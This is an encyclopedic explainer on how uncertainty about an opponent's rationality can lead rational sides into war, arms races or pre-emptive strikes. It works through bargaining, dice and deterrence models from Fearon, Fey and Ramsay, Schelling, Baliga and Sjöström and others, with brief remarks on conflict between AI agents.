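# Uncertainty about whether a counterpart is rational as a cause of conflict

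## What it means to doubt that an opponent is rational

In game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and in the study of war, doubt about an opponent's rationality is one explanation of why two sides fight when both would do better to settle. Two rational sides can still fight for this reason if one can't rule out that the other is irrational, or suspects that the other has this doubt about it. Political scientists have applied the idea to wars and nuclear crises, and some researchers now ask whether the same doubt could lead to conflict between advanced AI systems.

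In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight at all, given that fighting always costs something. In his example, two people dividing $100 can agree on a split or go to "war", which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, the costs of war create a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If p is the chance that side A wins, a and b are A's and B's costs of war as shares of the prize, and both sides are neutral about risk, this range includes every division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

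Both sides' expecting to gain from a war therefore explains little, because there was still a bargain that would have given both of them more. This result assumes that there is a true chance of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling on defeat, and that the sides can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Fearon thought these assumptions undemanding. He explained war by arguing that leaders hide or misstate what they know about their strength and resolve, and that they sometimes cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. He set irrational leaders aside while granting that they doubtless matter. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, point out that most formal work on war assumes both that leaders are rational and that their rationality is common knowledge, which excludes cases where a leader is rational but the opponent does not know it.

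### Rationality, types and equilibrium

In this literature, a rational player chooses whatever maximises their expected payoff and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The definition doesn't restrict the player's goals, so a fanatic who picks the best means to a monstrous end counts as rational. A negotiator with kind intentions is still irrational if they ignore clear evidence.

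Suppose Anna and Ben are driving towards a one-lane bridge from opposite directions. Stopping to let the other pass takes a minute. If both drive on, they meet in the middle and lose an hour each. If Anna is rational, she compares the certain loss of one minute with sixty minutes times the probability that Ben drives on, and she drives on only when that probability is below one in sixty.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. "Anna crosses, Ben waits" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that even a shared belief in everyone's rationality does not guarantee equilibrium play. If Anna and Ben each expect the other to wait, both drive on, and each has acted rationally on a false belief.

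Now suppose a friend privately tells Anna that Ben is a sensible driver, and tells Ben the same about Anna. Their rationality is now mutual knowledge, because each knows that the other is rational. But Anna doesn't know what Ben has heard. She may think that he believes she is reckless and will stop for her, so she may drive on. Her doubt about what Ben believes is a higher-order doubt. If the friend had told them both together, their rationality would have become common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) makes the same distinction with a class in which every student privately knows that the instructor will be late, and this becomes common knowledge when one of them says so aloud.

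In 1967–68 the economist John Harsanyi proposed representing what players do not know about each other by giving each player a "type", which stands for their private information. Ben might be a strategic type, who adapts to incentives, or an irrational type, who always drives on. Anna's prior doubt is the probability she gives to the irrational type at the start, and an equilibrium must include a plan for every type. If her prior doubt is 1 percent, it is still an equilibrium for Anna to cross and the strategic Ben to wait, because she loses 0.6 of a minute on average from the risk and would lose a whole minute by stopping. At 5 percent she loses three minutes on average from the risk, so the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, although Ben is still very probably harmless. More generally, *Approximate knowledge of rationality and correlated equilibria* proves that outcomes stay close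 to those of fully rational play once the players are confident enough of one another's rationality. The confidence required depends on the payoffs, and a smaller doubt is enough to matter when the collision would be worse.

By convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Harsanyi's successors mostly let players be unsure about payoffs but assumed that every type chooses optimally. Players in their models therefore could not suspect an opponent of being irrational. Harsanyi's mathematics does not require this assumption, and models of war with irrational types drop it.

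### Four kinds of behaviour that people call irrational

The irrational type in most of these models follows a fixed rule. Acharya and Grillo's "crazy" leaders always take the more aggressive of two actions, and in negotiations they make and accept only offers that give them an unreasonably large share. Threats and bribes don't change their behaviour. (The model also works if they take the aggressive action with high probability rather than always.) Theorists use such types partly for convenience, since they can take the type's behaviour as given and study how everyone else adapts to it.

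An opponent who errs at random differs from one who follows a fixed rule. A driver whose foot slips off the brake, for example, will most likely stop next time. Threats and rewards usually work on such an opponent, though nothing deters the slip itself. Concessions don't prevent accidents either, but wide safety margins and a quick way to contact the other side help guard against them.

Other people reason well about the world but too shallowly about each other. In a game called the Centipede, two players take turns, and each may either stop the game or pass. If they trusted each other to keep passing, each would expect a payoff of 3, but if the first player stops at once, each gets 1. A rational player would stop at the last move, so the other player would stop one move earlier, and so on back to the first move. To reason this way in the four-move version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of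 Philosophy describes, the player who moves first has to know, among other things, that his partner knows that he knows that she is rational. Longer games require more layers of such knowledge. A player who reasons through only two layers is still trying to maximise his payoff, but with a poor model of his opponent. Military analysts can fail in a related way when they have the same facts but forecast a war differently because it is too complicated for them. Fearon calls this bounded rationality and excludes it from his theory, though he suspected that it might be the more important cause of disagreement about who would win. A rational leader who sees an adversary stand firm should lower his estimate of his own chances of victory, and Fearon knew of no clear instance of a leader doing so in an international crisis.

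An opponent may also pursue unusual goals rationally. A leader may love risk and, like a compulsive gambler, keep playing until he has lost the state. Fearon offers Hitler as a possible example. Clifton's 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds spiteful agents, who act as if to minimise someone else's payoff, and "unforgiving" agents, who would rather punish a counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. All of these agents can reason flawlessly. When one of them is in a dispute, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, in which case Fearon's puzzle does not arise.

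### A leader who prefers ruin to surrender

These distinctions are hard to apply to an actual opponent. Suppose the leader of a losing country turns down terms that would leave his army and capital intact, and announces that the nation will burn before it signs. He may be obeying a code of honour that admits no exceptions. He may have panicked, and would sign tomorrow. He may believe that the enemy is about to give up, and not have thought about how the enemy will read his refusal. He may really rank ruin above surrender. Or he may be an ordinary rational leader who is bluffing for better terms. His refusal and his speech are the same in every case. The speech helps very little because, as Fearon proves, if an announcement that leaders can make without losing anything softened the other side's demands, every kind of leader would make it, so the other side learns nothing from hearing it.

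Outsiders would learn more by changing the leader's incentives and watching how he responds. If he cannot bear humiliation, he might accept the same defeat under another name, whereas a man bound by an absolute code would still refuse. If he is panicking, he might calm down with time, and if his forecast is wrong, seeing the enemy's reserves might correct it. But each such test means making a new offer in the middle of a war, and a bluffer has good reason to fail it on purpose. In the extreme case no test would help, because a leader who prefers ruin to surrender on any terms looks, from outside, exactly like one following a fixed rule. Clifton observes that two unforgiving agents who want different settlements behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit to anything.

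So outsiders tend to use a leader's manner to guess whether he is rational. Acharya and Grillo cite a *New York Times* report that in late 2005 the American general John Abizaid expressed concern that Iran's new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, "seemed unbalanced, crazy even". It is unclear from the remark which kind of irrationality Abizaid meant, and the right policy depends on the kind. Clifton raises the possibility that an AI system that infers human preferences from behaviour could make a similar mistake. People in negotiations often assume that they must lose whatever the other side gains, and the system could take this error for spite.

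### Why a tough opponent is not an irrational one

Most models of crisis bargaining include a milder kind of uncertainty about the opponent, who may be "tough" or "lenient". Acharya and Grillo stress that even the tough type accepts any offer better than what it expects to get by refusing.

Suppose, in Fearon's example of splitting $100, that war costs side B only $5. B then values war at $45, so it will turn down $40 but take $46. A still values war at $30, so both sides prefer any split that gives B between $45 and $70 to war. But A may not know B's costs. If A offers slightly more than $45, it keeps about $55 for certain. If it offers slightly more than $30, it keeps about $70 from a lenient B, whose war costs $20, but ends up at war with a tough B, whose war costs $5. The low offer is the better gamble whenever A thinks the chance that B is tough is below three in eight. Two rational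 sides can therefore go to war even when there is a split they would both prefer.

An irrational B who insists on $80 won't settle for any amount that A would be willing to pay. Paying $80 would leave A with $20, which is less than war is worth to A, so A fights. If B insists on $65 instead, A pays. A lenient B therefore has more to gain from pretending to be irrational than from pretending to be tough. If it passes for tough, it can get about $45 from an A who makes the offers, but if it passes for irrational and chooses its demand well, it can get almost $70.

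### The doubt among the causes of conflict

Clifton's essay, part of a series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, extends Fearon's answers into a list of the ways rational agents can end up in a conflict they would all have preferred to avoid. They may have private information about their willingness or ability to fight that they cannot or will not disclose. They may be unable to commit to peace, as when a rising power cannot promise not to exploit its future strength. Or they may miscoordinate, for instance by binding themselves to demands that turn out to be incompatible. Fearon omits this last cause because he assumes that agents settle on an efficient equilibrium where one exists. Clifton claims that the list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases.

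Doubt about whether an opponent is rational is a problem of private information. Ben knows whether he is reckless, but Anna does not, and if he is strategic he may benefit from leaving her unsure. This cause of conflict would disappear if he were able and willing to show her how he makes decisions, so it matters whether AI agents could inspect one another's reasoning.

The fit is imperfect because Clifton's taxonomy covers only agents who maximise expected utility. It includes Anna's collision with a strategic Ben whom she misjudged, but not her collision with a truly reckless Ben, unless we redescribe him as a maximiser who values driving on above everything else. He would then be an agent for whom conflict is not costly, like the spiteful and the unforgiving. But some payoff function will fit almost any pattern of conduct, so if we allow such redescriptions, "rational" excludes hardly anything.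 Clifton considers agents for whom conflict is literally costless quite unlikely, but even if none exist, war can result when someone assigns a positive probability to facing one.

### From doubt to fighting

This can happen when a rational side acts on its doubt. On the bridge that means stopping, which is peaceful, but between armed states it may mean conflict. Deterrence works only on an opponent who responds to threats, so a government that fears its rival won't respond may strike first, or stand firm where it would otherwise have made an offer.

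An opponent can also exploit this doubt. Suppose that reckless drivers always flash their headlights before the bridge, that strategic ones do so one time in ten, and that Anna's prior doubt is 1 percent. When Ben flashes, Bayes' rule raises her doubt to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 percent, and she stops. If Ben is strategic and understands this, he will want to flash every time. Acharya and Grillo call this incentive the reputation motive, and Richard Nixon hoped to benefit from it in Vietnam with what he called his madman theory. But if every strategic driver flashes, Anna learns nothing from the flash, so her doubt stays at 1 percent and she drives on. She may drive on even when her doubt is higher, to discourage others from flashing, which Acharya and Grillo call the defence motive. If Ben flashed and counted on her to stop, the two then meet in the middle of the bridge even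 though neither is reckless.

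## How common knowledge of rationality rules out some wars

Anna could misjudge a strategic Ben because his rationality was not common knowledge. By contrast, Patty and Weber (2006) proved in *Agreeing to fight* that two countries will never go to war if their rationality is common knowledge and three other conditions hold. The first is that both countries are rational. The second is that war is inefficient, meaning everyone knows in advance that the two countries' payoffs will add up to less after a war than without one. The third is that war needs both countries' consent, meaning each chooses to fight or to defer and war occurs only if both choose to fight.

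In a 2001 draft, Patty and Weber gave a short proof that war cannot happen in equilibrium. If it did, each country would have to expect at least as much from war as from peace, because either could have had peace by deferring. But war leaves less to share than peace does, so at least one country must expect less from war and would do better to defer.

This proof works if both countries assess the war in the same way, but not, as it stands, if they have different private information. Suppose that in Fearon's $100 example war costs each side $20, and each has secret reports that put its own chance of winning at 80 percent. Each then expects war to be worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60. These expectations add up to $120, although the war will leave the two sides only $60 between them. Both know that war is wasteful but still expect to gain from it, so the contradiction disappears. The proof also never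 uses the condition that rationality is common knowledge, which suggests that a step is missing.

Patty and Weber point to economics for this step. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates of how likely something is, those estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied this idea to markets in what economists call the no-trade theorem. Once people hold the assets that suit them best, new private information alone will not lead them to trade, because a rational buyer asks what the seller must have seen to be willing to sell.

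To explain why democracies rarely fight one another, Patty and Weber argued that democracies are more likely to meet the theorem's conditions because groups tend to decide better than individuals. They cited a survey of 139 psychological studies in which groups usually did better than the average individual, though not quite as well as the best one. This is weak evidence that governments have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Their account also implies that two democracies may fight if one does not see the other as a democracy. They supported this by citing the political scientist John Owen, who described several conflicts between arguably democratic countries in which most citizens on one side did not regard the other country as a democracy.

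### Betting on the higher die

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) supplies the missing step, starting with a dice game. Suppose Anna and Ben each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce simultaneously whether they agree to play. If both agree, each pays a small cost c, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If they tie, neither wins anything, but both still pay c. If either declines, both get 0. The cost represents the waste of war, and each roll represents what a country privately knows about its own forces.

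Suppose first that Anna thinks only about her own roll and treats Ben's number as equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. With a 4 she would beat three numbers and lose to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 − c, which is positive because Fey and Ramsay assume that c is below 1/6. With a 3 she expects to lose 1/6 + c. She therefore plays on a 4, 5 or 6, and Ben, reasoning the same way, does too.

But Anna can work this out about Ben. If he agrees to play, his number must be at least 4, so she can at best tie if she has a 4. She declines, and so does Ben when he has a 4.

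Now only a 5 or a 6 seems good enough to play. If Anna has a 5 and Ben agrees to play, she will either tie with another 5 or lose to a 6, so she declines again. Ben also declines with a 5.

The only roll left to consider is a 6. If both players agree to play only on a 6, every game ends in a tie, and each player pays c and gains nothing. So neither agrees to play on any roll, even though a player with a 6 cannot lose.

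Each round of this argument depends on the one before. Anna refuses to play a 6 because she expects Ben to refuse a 5. He refuses a 5 because he expects her to refuse a 4, and she refuses a 4 because she expects him to refuse a 3. Common knowledge of rationality guarantees each of these expectations, however many rounds the argument takes.

Fey and Ramsay's general theorem allows for any private information about the chance of victory, the costs of war and the likely settlement. Let W be the set of all situations in which war happens. A war is public, so both countries know when they are in W. Whatever else country 1 knows at that point, it must expect its chance of victory, p₁, to be at least as large as its share in a settlement, r₁, plus its cost of war, c₁. Otherwise it would settle. If this is true in every case that country 1 can tell apart, it is also true on average over the whole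 of W. The same goes for country 2, so on average over W:

p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂

But the chances of victory add up to 1, and so do the shares in a settlement. The inequality would therefore require 1 to be at least 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. The two countries cannot both keep their estimates of 80 percent once each learns that the other also wants to fight. The proof requires a common prior because it averages over W with the same probabilities for both countries.

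The theorem applies to an explanation of war that the historian Geoffrey Blainey made famous, in which both sides fight because both expect to do well.

### A one percent chance of a naive opponent

The argument depends on Anna treating Ben's agreement as bad news about his number. Now suppose both are rational, but each assigns a small probability e, their prior doubt, to the other being naive and playing on any roll of 4 or more. Each knows that the other has this doubt.

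A 5 is still not worth playing. A naive opponent who agrees to play has a 4, a 5 or a 6, so a player with a 5 is equally likely to win, tie or lose, and the cost of playing makes that a losing bet. A 4 does worse. Rational players therefore play only with a 6, if at all.

With a 6, Anna beats a naive Ben's 4 and his 5 and ties with his 6. A rational Ben agrees only if he also has a 6, and even then only with some probability q. Each number comes up one time in six, so agreeing with a 6 is worth

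[e(2 − 3c) − (1 − e)qc] / 6

to Anna. When the doubt is small, this is positive if rational players never agree and negative if they always do. In an equilibrium where both follow the same plan it must be exactly zero, which gives

q = e(2/c − 3) / (1 − e).

With a doubt of 1 percent and a cost of 0.05, q is about 37 percent. When two rational players both have a 6, they play about 14 percent of the time, tie, and lose 0.05 each. If the doubt is above about 2.6 percent, they play every time both have a 6. Less doubt is enough for that when the cost is lower, and at a cost of 0.01 it takes only about half a percent.

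These fights are rare because both players must first roll a 6. Two rational players fight in about 0.4 percent of all games, compared with a quarter for two naive players. At the 1 percent doubt there are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one player agrees to fight on every 6 and the other never does, so rational players never fight each other. But the game gives Anna and Ben no basis for deciding which of them should hold back.

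Patty and Weber wrote that war requires each leader to believe that the other is weaker and irrational. In the dice game, the players need only suspect this. Anna and Ben aren't afraid of each other, and each plays in the hope of winning money from an irrational opponent.

Economists have proved similar results about trade. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, shows that even very small doubts about other traders' rationality make arbitrarily large volumes of trade possible. This can happen even when the traders know that they are all rational, know that they all know it, and so on for any finite number of layers, short of common knowledge. Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, find that one party's slight suspicion that the other is irrational can make a trade acceptable to both. They also find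 that common knowledge of rationality rules out speculative trade even between people with different priors. Fey and Ramsay, by contrast, think that sufficiently different priors might make war possible even with common knowledge of rationality.

Inferring strength from someone's willingness to fight can also fail when everyone is rational. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (American Journal of Political Science, 2020) points out that a country may want to attack because it has favourable information about the balance of power or because it is highly resolved. An opponent who can't tell which has less reason to become pessimistic. In the dice game, Ben might sometimes play a low number because he cares a great deal about the prize. Anna then can't infer from his agreement that he rolled high, just as she couldn't if he might be naive.

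### Errors that do no harm

A 1 percent chance of a naive opponent has this effect even though Fey and Ramsay prove that their theorem survives some failures of rationality on both sides. They allow leaders to overlook or ignore evidence, within two limits. First, a leader must be "nondeluded", meaning that he never rules out the situation he is actually in. Second, his information must be "nested", meaning that if the possibilities he considers in one situation overlap with those he considers in another, one set contains the other.

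Suppose an aide reports to a leader whenever the enemy's new guns work, and keeps quiet when they don't. A fully rational leader infers from silence that the guns don't work, but an inattentive leader goes on thinking that they may or may not work. After a report, the inattentive leader considers only the possibility that the guns work, and after silence he considers both possibilities. His information is nested, so the theorem still holds. It also holds for some leaders who take in good news and ignore bad news. Such leaders know less than they could, but their broadest sets of possibilities still divide up the situations without overlap, which is enough for the averaging argument to work.

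The argument fails if the sets overlap in other ways. Fey and Ramsay give an example in which war happens in three situations, and country 1 would win only in the second. In the first situation it thinks it may be in the first or the second, and in the third it thinks it may be in the second or the third. The possibility of being in the second therefore raises its estimate of its chances in both situations where it would lose. With the probabilities in the example, country 1 always puts its chance of victory at 60 percent or more, while country 2, which cannot tell the three situations apart, puts its own at about 57 percent. If the alternative is an even split and war costs each side less than about 7 percent of the prize, both prefer to fight.

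The naive dice player makes none of these mistakes. He reads his own die correctly, and before anyone has spoken he gives the right odds for the other one. But he never asks on which numbers his opponent would agree to play, so he responds as if the opponent would agree on every roll, which nobody does. Fey and Ramsay's biased leaders may be confused about the world, but they know when a war is about to begin, and they choose their best reply to the opponent's actual plan.

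Another difference is that Fey and Ramsay assume each side's way of processing information is common knowledge. A leader in their model may face an inattentive opponent, but he knows how that inattention works and can allow for it. In the dice game, rational players fight because they do not know whether the opponent is naive. So the extension shows that some weaknesses are harmless when everyone knows about them, but it is much less reassuring for a leader who is unsure how his opponent thinks.

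### Not knowing what the enemy knows

In the dice game, rational players fight only if they doubt each other's rationality. If Anna were certain that Ben was rational and would play only on a 6, she would expect a tie at best and refuse to play. In bargaining, a higher-order doubt can be enough to cause conflict. Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* models two rational countries, one of which does not know how much the other has learned about its strength.

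Suppose countries A and B are bargaining over $100, and war would cost each of them $10. A is either weak, with a 40 percent chance of winning, or strong, with an 80 percent chance. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. War against a weak A is worth $50 to B, so if B knows A is weak, it will give up at most $50. War against a strong A is worth only $10 to B. If B has no inside information and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A is strong, it values war at $14 (0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $50), so it will let A have $85 and keep $15.

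Now suppose that A is weak and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B has learned this from a spy. A could safely demand $50. If it demands $85, as a strong A would, it has a 90 percent chance of getting the money and a 10 percent chance of ending up in a war worth $30 to it. The bluff brings an average of 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 30 = $79.50, so a rational A bluffs. If B does have a spy, B fights, even though both countries know that A is weak and agree about who is likely to win. The only fact A is missing is that B knows. In this example, every equilibrium carries some risk of war unless A thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that B has a spy.

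Chadefaux shows that further rounds of bargaining, in which A could demand $85 first and back down if B refused, need not remove the risk of war. B may be more or less sure that A is weak, and A would like to lower its demands slowly, to collect as much as possible from the most credulous kind of B before making an offer that a well-informed B would take. But a B that knows A is weak won't wait forever. In one of Chadefaux's examples, a weak A again wins 40 percent of the time, and a settlement loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. Such a B would then wait for about three rounds at most, so four possible kinds of B may be enough to make a guaranteed peace impossible.

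B could also tell A that it knows, but it could send the same message if it had no spy. Like the announcements in Fearon's proof, which have no direct effect on payoffs, this message leaves the probability of war unchanged.

A leader who feigns irrationality, as in Acharya and Grillo's model, can likewise face an opponent who already knows the leader is rational. Common knowledge that both sides are rational would prevent that bluff, but not a bluff about strength. Patty and Weber's theorem doesn't apply to the war Chadefaux describes, because B can start it without A's consent.

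### When one side can start a war alone

The consent condition is the theorem's weakest point as a description of international politics. Patty and Weber defend it by restricting the theorem to protracted wars, in which both sides fight. An invaded country can always give up, but it may lose everything by doing so, whereas a country that defers in their model keeps its peacetime payoff.

Fey and Ramsay give an example of a war that can happen even when neither side has private information and both sides' rationality is common knowledge. Two equally strong countries each choose whether to stand firm or negotiate. If both negotiate, they split the prize evenly. If only one stands firm, it takes the whole prize. If both stand firm, they fight, and each can expect half the prize minus its cost of war. As long as that cost is less than half the prize, each side does better by standing firm whatever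 the other does, so they fight. Fey and Ramsay accept that such situations may exist, but they exclude them to isolate wars that come from mutual optimism. They do this by assuming that the terms of a settlement do not depend on who backed down.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that Fey and Ramsay's result depends mostly on the assumption that either country can impose a settlement by choosing to negotiate. Suppose war is worth a quarter of the prize to each country, and the settlement on offer gives four fifths to one and one fifth to the other. The second country would rather fight, but the first can impose the settlement, so the assumption guarantees peace whatever either country believes.

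Fey and Ramsay argued that if two countries were about to fight and had a hotline, at least one would want to call with an offer the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if a satisfied country could always prevent an attack by continuing to talk, it would never need to offer anything. In the version of the game they build to test this, the dissatisfied country never gets more than it already has, even when it would do better by fighting.

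They also think that a bet is a poor model of a crisis. Someone with a 6 wants to look weak so that the other player will accept the bet, and someone with a 2 has no reason to accept, so a player who agrees reveals a good roll. In a crisis, both strong and weak countries want to look strong to get better terms without fighting. Standing firm may be a bluff, and a country can prove that it isn't bluffing only by running a real risk of war. This seems right for disputes in which one side threatens force to get a better deal. The dice game is a better model of wars that both sides would rather fight than call off.

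In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay let either side start a war without the other's consent. Common knowledge of rationality then guarantees much less. For example, both sides attacking is always an equilibrium, because a country that expects to be attacked loses nothing in their model by attacking too.

War can also be likely even when neither side would choose it based only on its own information. In one example, peace gives each country half the prize. Each country has a one in three chance of having a military weakness that only it knows about. A sound country beats a weak one 65 percent of the time, and all other wars are even. A sound country that doesn't know whether its opponent is weak therefore has a 55 percent chance of winning. If war costs 10 percent of the prize, fighting is worth 45 percent of it, less than the half that peace provides.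 Fighting is worth even less to a weak country.

But suppose every sound country is expected to attack. A country's own choice then matters only if its opponent is weak, because a sound opponent will start a war anyway. Against a weak opponent, war is worth 65 − 10 = 55 percent of the prize to a sound country, so it does better to attack. Weak countries still prefer peace. There is peace only if both countries are weak, so the probability of war is 8/9. Nobody attacking is also an equilibrium, and even common knowledge that both countries are rational doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

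Fey and Ramsay prove that, when countries do not randomise, such games have a peaceful equilibrium only if neither country could ever receive private information that, by itself, would make war look better than the settlement. If there is even a small chance that one country has such information, every equilibrium carries some risk of war, however well each side understands that the other is rational.

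## Attacking first out of fear that the other side cannot be deterred

A government that doubts whether its rival can be deterred may strike first. War can therefore start even when neither side is bluffing and both would prefer peace.

Suppose countries A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or strike. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
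|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | L |
| A strikes | 2 | 1 |

L is lower than 1, so waiting while the other side strikes is the worst outcome. A has no wish to attack a peaceful B, since that would bring it 2 instead of 3. But suppose A puts the chance that B will strike at q. Holding back then brings A 3(1 − q) + Lq on average, and striking brings it 2(1 − q) + q. Holding back is better only while

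q < 1 / (2 − L).

If L is 0, A waits unless it thinks an attack is at least as likely as not. If L is −7, a one in nine chance of attack is enough to make A strike first, and if L is −97, a one in 99 chance is enough. A loses only 1 by attacking a B that would have kept the peace, but it loses 1 − L by waiting for a B that attacks. The more damage a surprise attack would do, the less doubt about B is needed to make war rational. At L = −97, A may attack an opponent that it believes is 98 percent likely to be harmless.

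In the one-lane bridge example, doubt made Anna more cautious. She stopped when she feared that Ben was reckless, because her worst outcome was meeting him in the middle. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) finds that, in a bargaining model, expecting aggression can have either effect. It makes a side more aggressive if moving first brings a large advantage and the losses from conflict are small, and more cautious otherwise.

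Nuclear strategists worked out this kind of threshold around 1960. Ellsberg (1960), working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called it the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. His version leaves out simultaneous attacks, so a country that strikes gets the same payoff whatever its opponent was about to do. The critical risk is then the loss from striking divided by the loss from being struck, both compared with peace. With the payoffs above, it is (3 − 2) / (3 − L), or 1 percent when L is −97. Ellsberg listed impulsive or erratic behaviour and unauthorised acts by subordinates among the reasons the United States could not treat the chance of a Soviet attack as zero.

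Ellsberg's remedy could work even if that doubt remained. If B moves its missiles from exposed bases to submarines, A can no longer destroy them by striking first, and A's payoff from a first strike falls towards what it would get by waiting and being struck. The critical risk then rises towards 1, and A holds back even if it is nearly sure that B will attack. For the same reason, Ellsberg criticised a proposal to put unprotected missiles in Europe. They would have been useful in an American first strike but would probably not have survived a Soviet one, so they would have given Soviet leaders more reason to fear waiting.

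### Fear of the other side's fear

So far q has been fixed, but B may also strike because it fears A. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether a small initial fear could grow in this way between two people who both calculate correctly.

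In his first model it does not. Each player has some probability of attacking even when he should not, because he is irrational, has unusual preferences or makes a mistake, and both players know both probabilities. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. If each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, choosing to hold back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If one player's chance is 80 percent, the other does better to attack, and the first expects this and attacks too. War is certain if either player's chance is above 50 percent. If both are below 50 percent, the only attacks are the irrational ones the players already feared.

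Because both players know how large the original danger is, their fears do not build up. If the danger is too small to make either player attack, both can see that, and neither has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear. Schelling got a true spiral when he dropped this kind of calculation and assumed that people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened. The burglar sees the householder's hand shake, grows more nervous, and frightens the householder further.

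Rational governments can enter a similar spiral if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and a system that makes the first error less often usually makes the second more often. When the risk of attack rises, a government has reason to require less evidence before it retaliates. This makes an accidental war more likely, which gives the other government reason to do the same. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check what instructions the other has given its officers.

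Schelling therefore thought that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. It might also gain by giving up its own ability to attack by surprise. In the game above with L at −7, suppose A can no longer surprise B, so it gets 1 from striking in every case. A then holds back until the chance that B attacks reaches one in five instead of one in nine. If B knows this, it has less reason to fear A.

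### How a one percent chance can spread to everyone

Small fears can also grow between fully rational players if each is unsure how much the other dislikes aggression. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) prove this for two countries that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains a small amount m if the other does not build. A country that does not build while the other does loses d, which is more than any country's cost of building.

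A country whose c is below m builds whatever the other does. Every other country would prefer that nobody build, but would build if it were sure that its opponent was going to. If it thinks the opponent will build with probability p, it builds when

c < (1 − p)m + pd.

Suppose that d is 10, m is 0.05, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. Then 1 percent of possible countries have costs below 0.05 and build regardless of what the other side does. Given a 1 percent chance of facing one of them, any country with a cost below about 0.15 also builds, which raises the share that build to 3 percent. With a 3 percent chance of facing an armed opponent, countries with costs up to about 0.35 build, or 7 percent of the total. The share then rises to 15, 31 and 62 percent, and at the next step every country builds. This is the only equilibrium, even though there is a 98 percent chance that each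 country would prefer to stay unarmed if the other did.

The spread reaches everyone, however small m is, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the share of countries with costs of c or less. To see why, take a country with cost c that expects every country with a lower cost to build. Staying unarmed exposes it to an average loss of F(c) × d, and building costs it c. When the condition holds, no country in the range has a reason to stop the chain. An even spread of costs always meets it. But if the other 99 percent of countries all had costs between 2 and 5, a 1 percent danger would persuade nobody else, and the fear would stop where it began.

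This explains the difference from Schelling's first model, in which a player either attacks irrationally or shares the common payoffs, with no players in between who need only a little more fear to attack. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the chain can't start if one country's preferences are common knowledge. The political scientist Robert Jervis had blamed such spirals partly on leaders who do not understand them, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model they happen even though the leaders understand them perfectly.

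The countries that start the spread of fear may be rational. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a leader might enjoy the prestige of having nuclear weapons, want to please an important constituency, or have cheap access to nuclear material. Fear spreads the same way whether the 1 percent are rational leaders with such motives or irrational ones following a fixed rule, because others respond only to the chance that they will build weapons.

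### What talking can change

Baliga and Sjöström find an arrangement in which talk works, unlike in Fearon's proof, even though an aggressive country would gain by calling itself peaceful. Countries with the lowest costs of arming call themselves doves and build weapons anyway. Those with slightly higher costs call themselves hawks. All others call themselves doves and stay unarmed if the opponent also claims to be a dove.

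If both say "hawk", neither builds weapons, because a country that builds regardless would have said "dove". If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. A country in the middle group is tempted to build, but would hate to build needlessly or be the only one unarmed, so it accepts more arms races in return for knowing what its opponent will do.

With the numbers above, their equations put about 7 percent of countries in the lowest-cost group and 11 percent among the hawks. Two countries that would certainly have armed without talks now both stay unarmed about two thirds of the time. If only one country in 10,000 would arm whatever the other did, that figure rises to about 96 percent. The arrangement works because it removes the hawks from the countries that say "dove". Fear has to spread from each country to slightly more reluctant ones, and removing the hawks breaks that chain.

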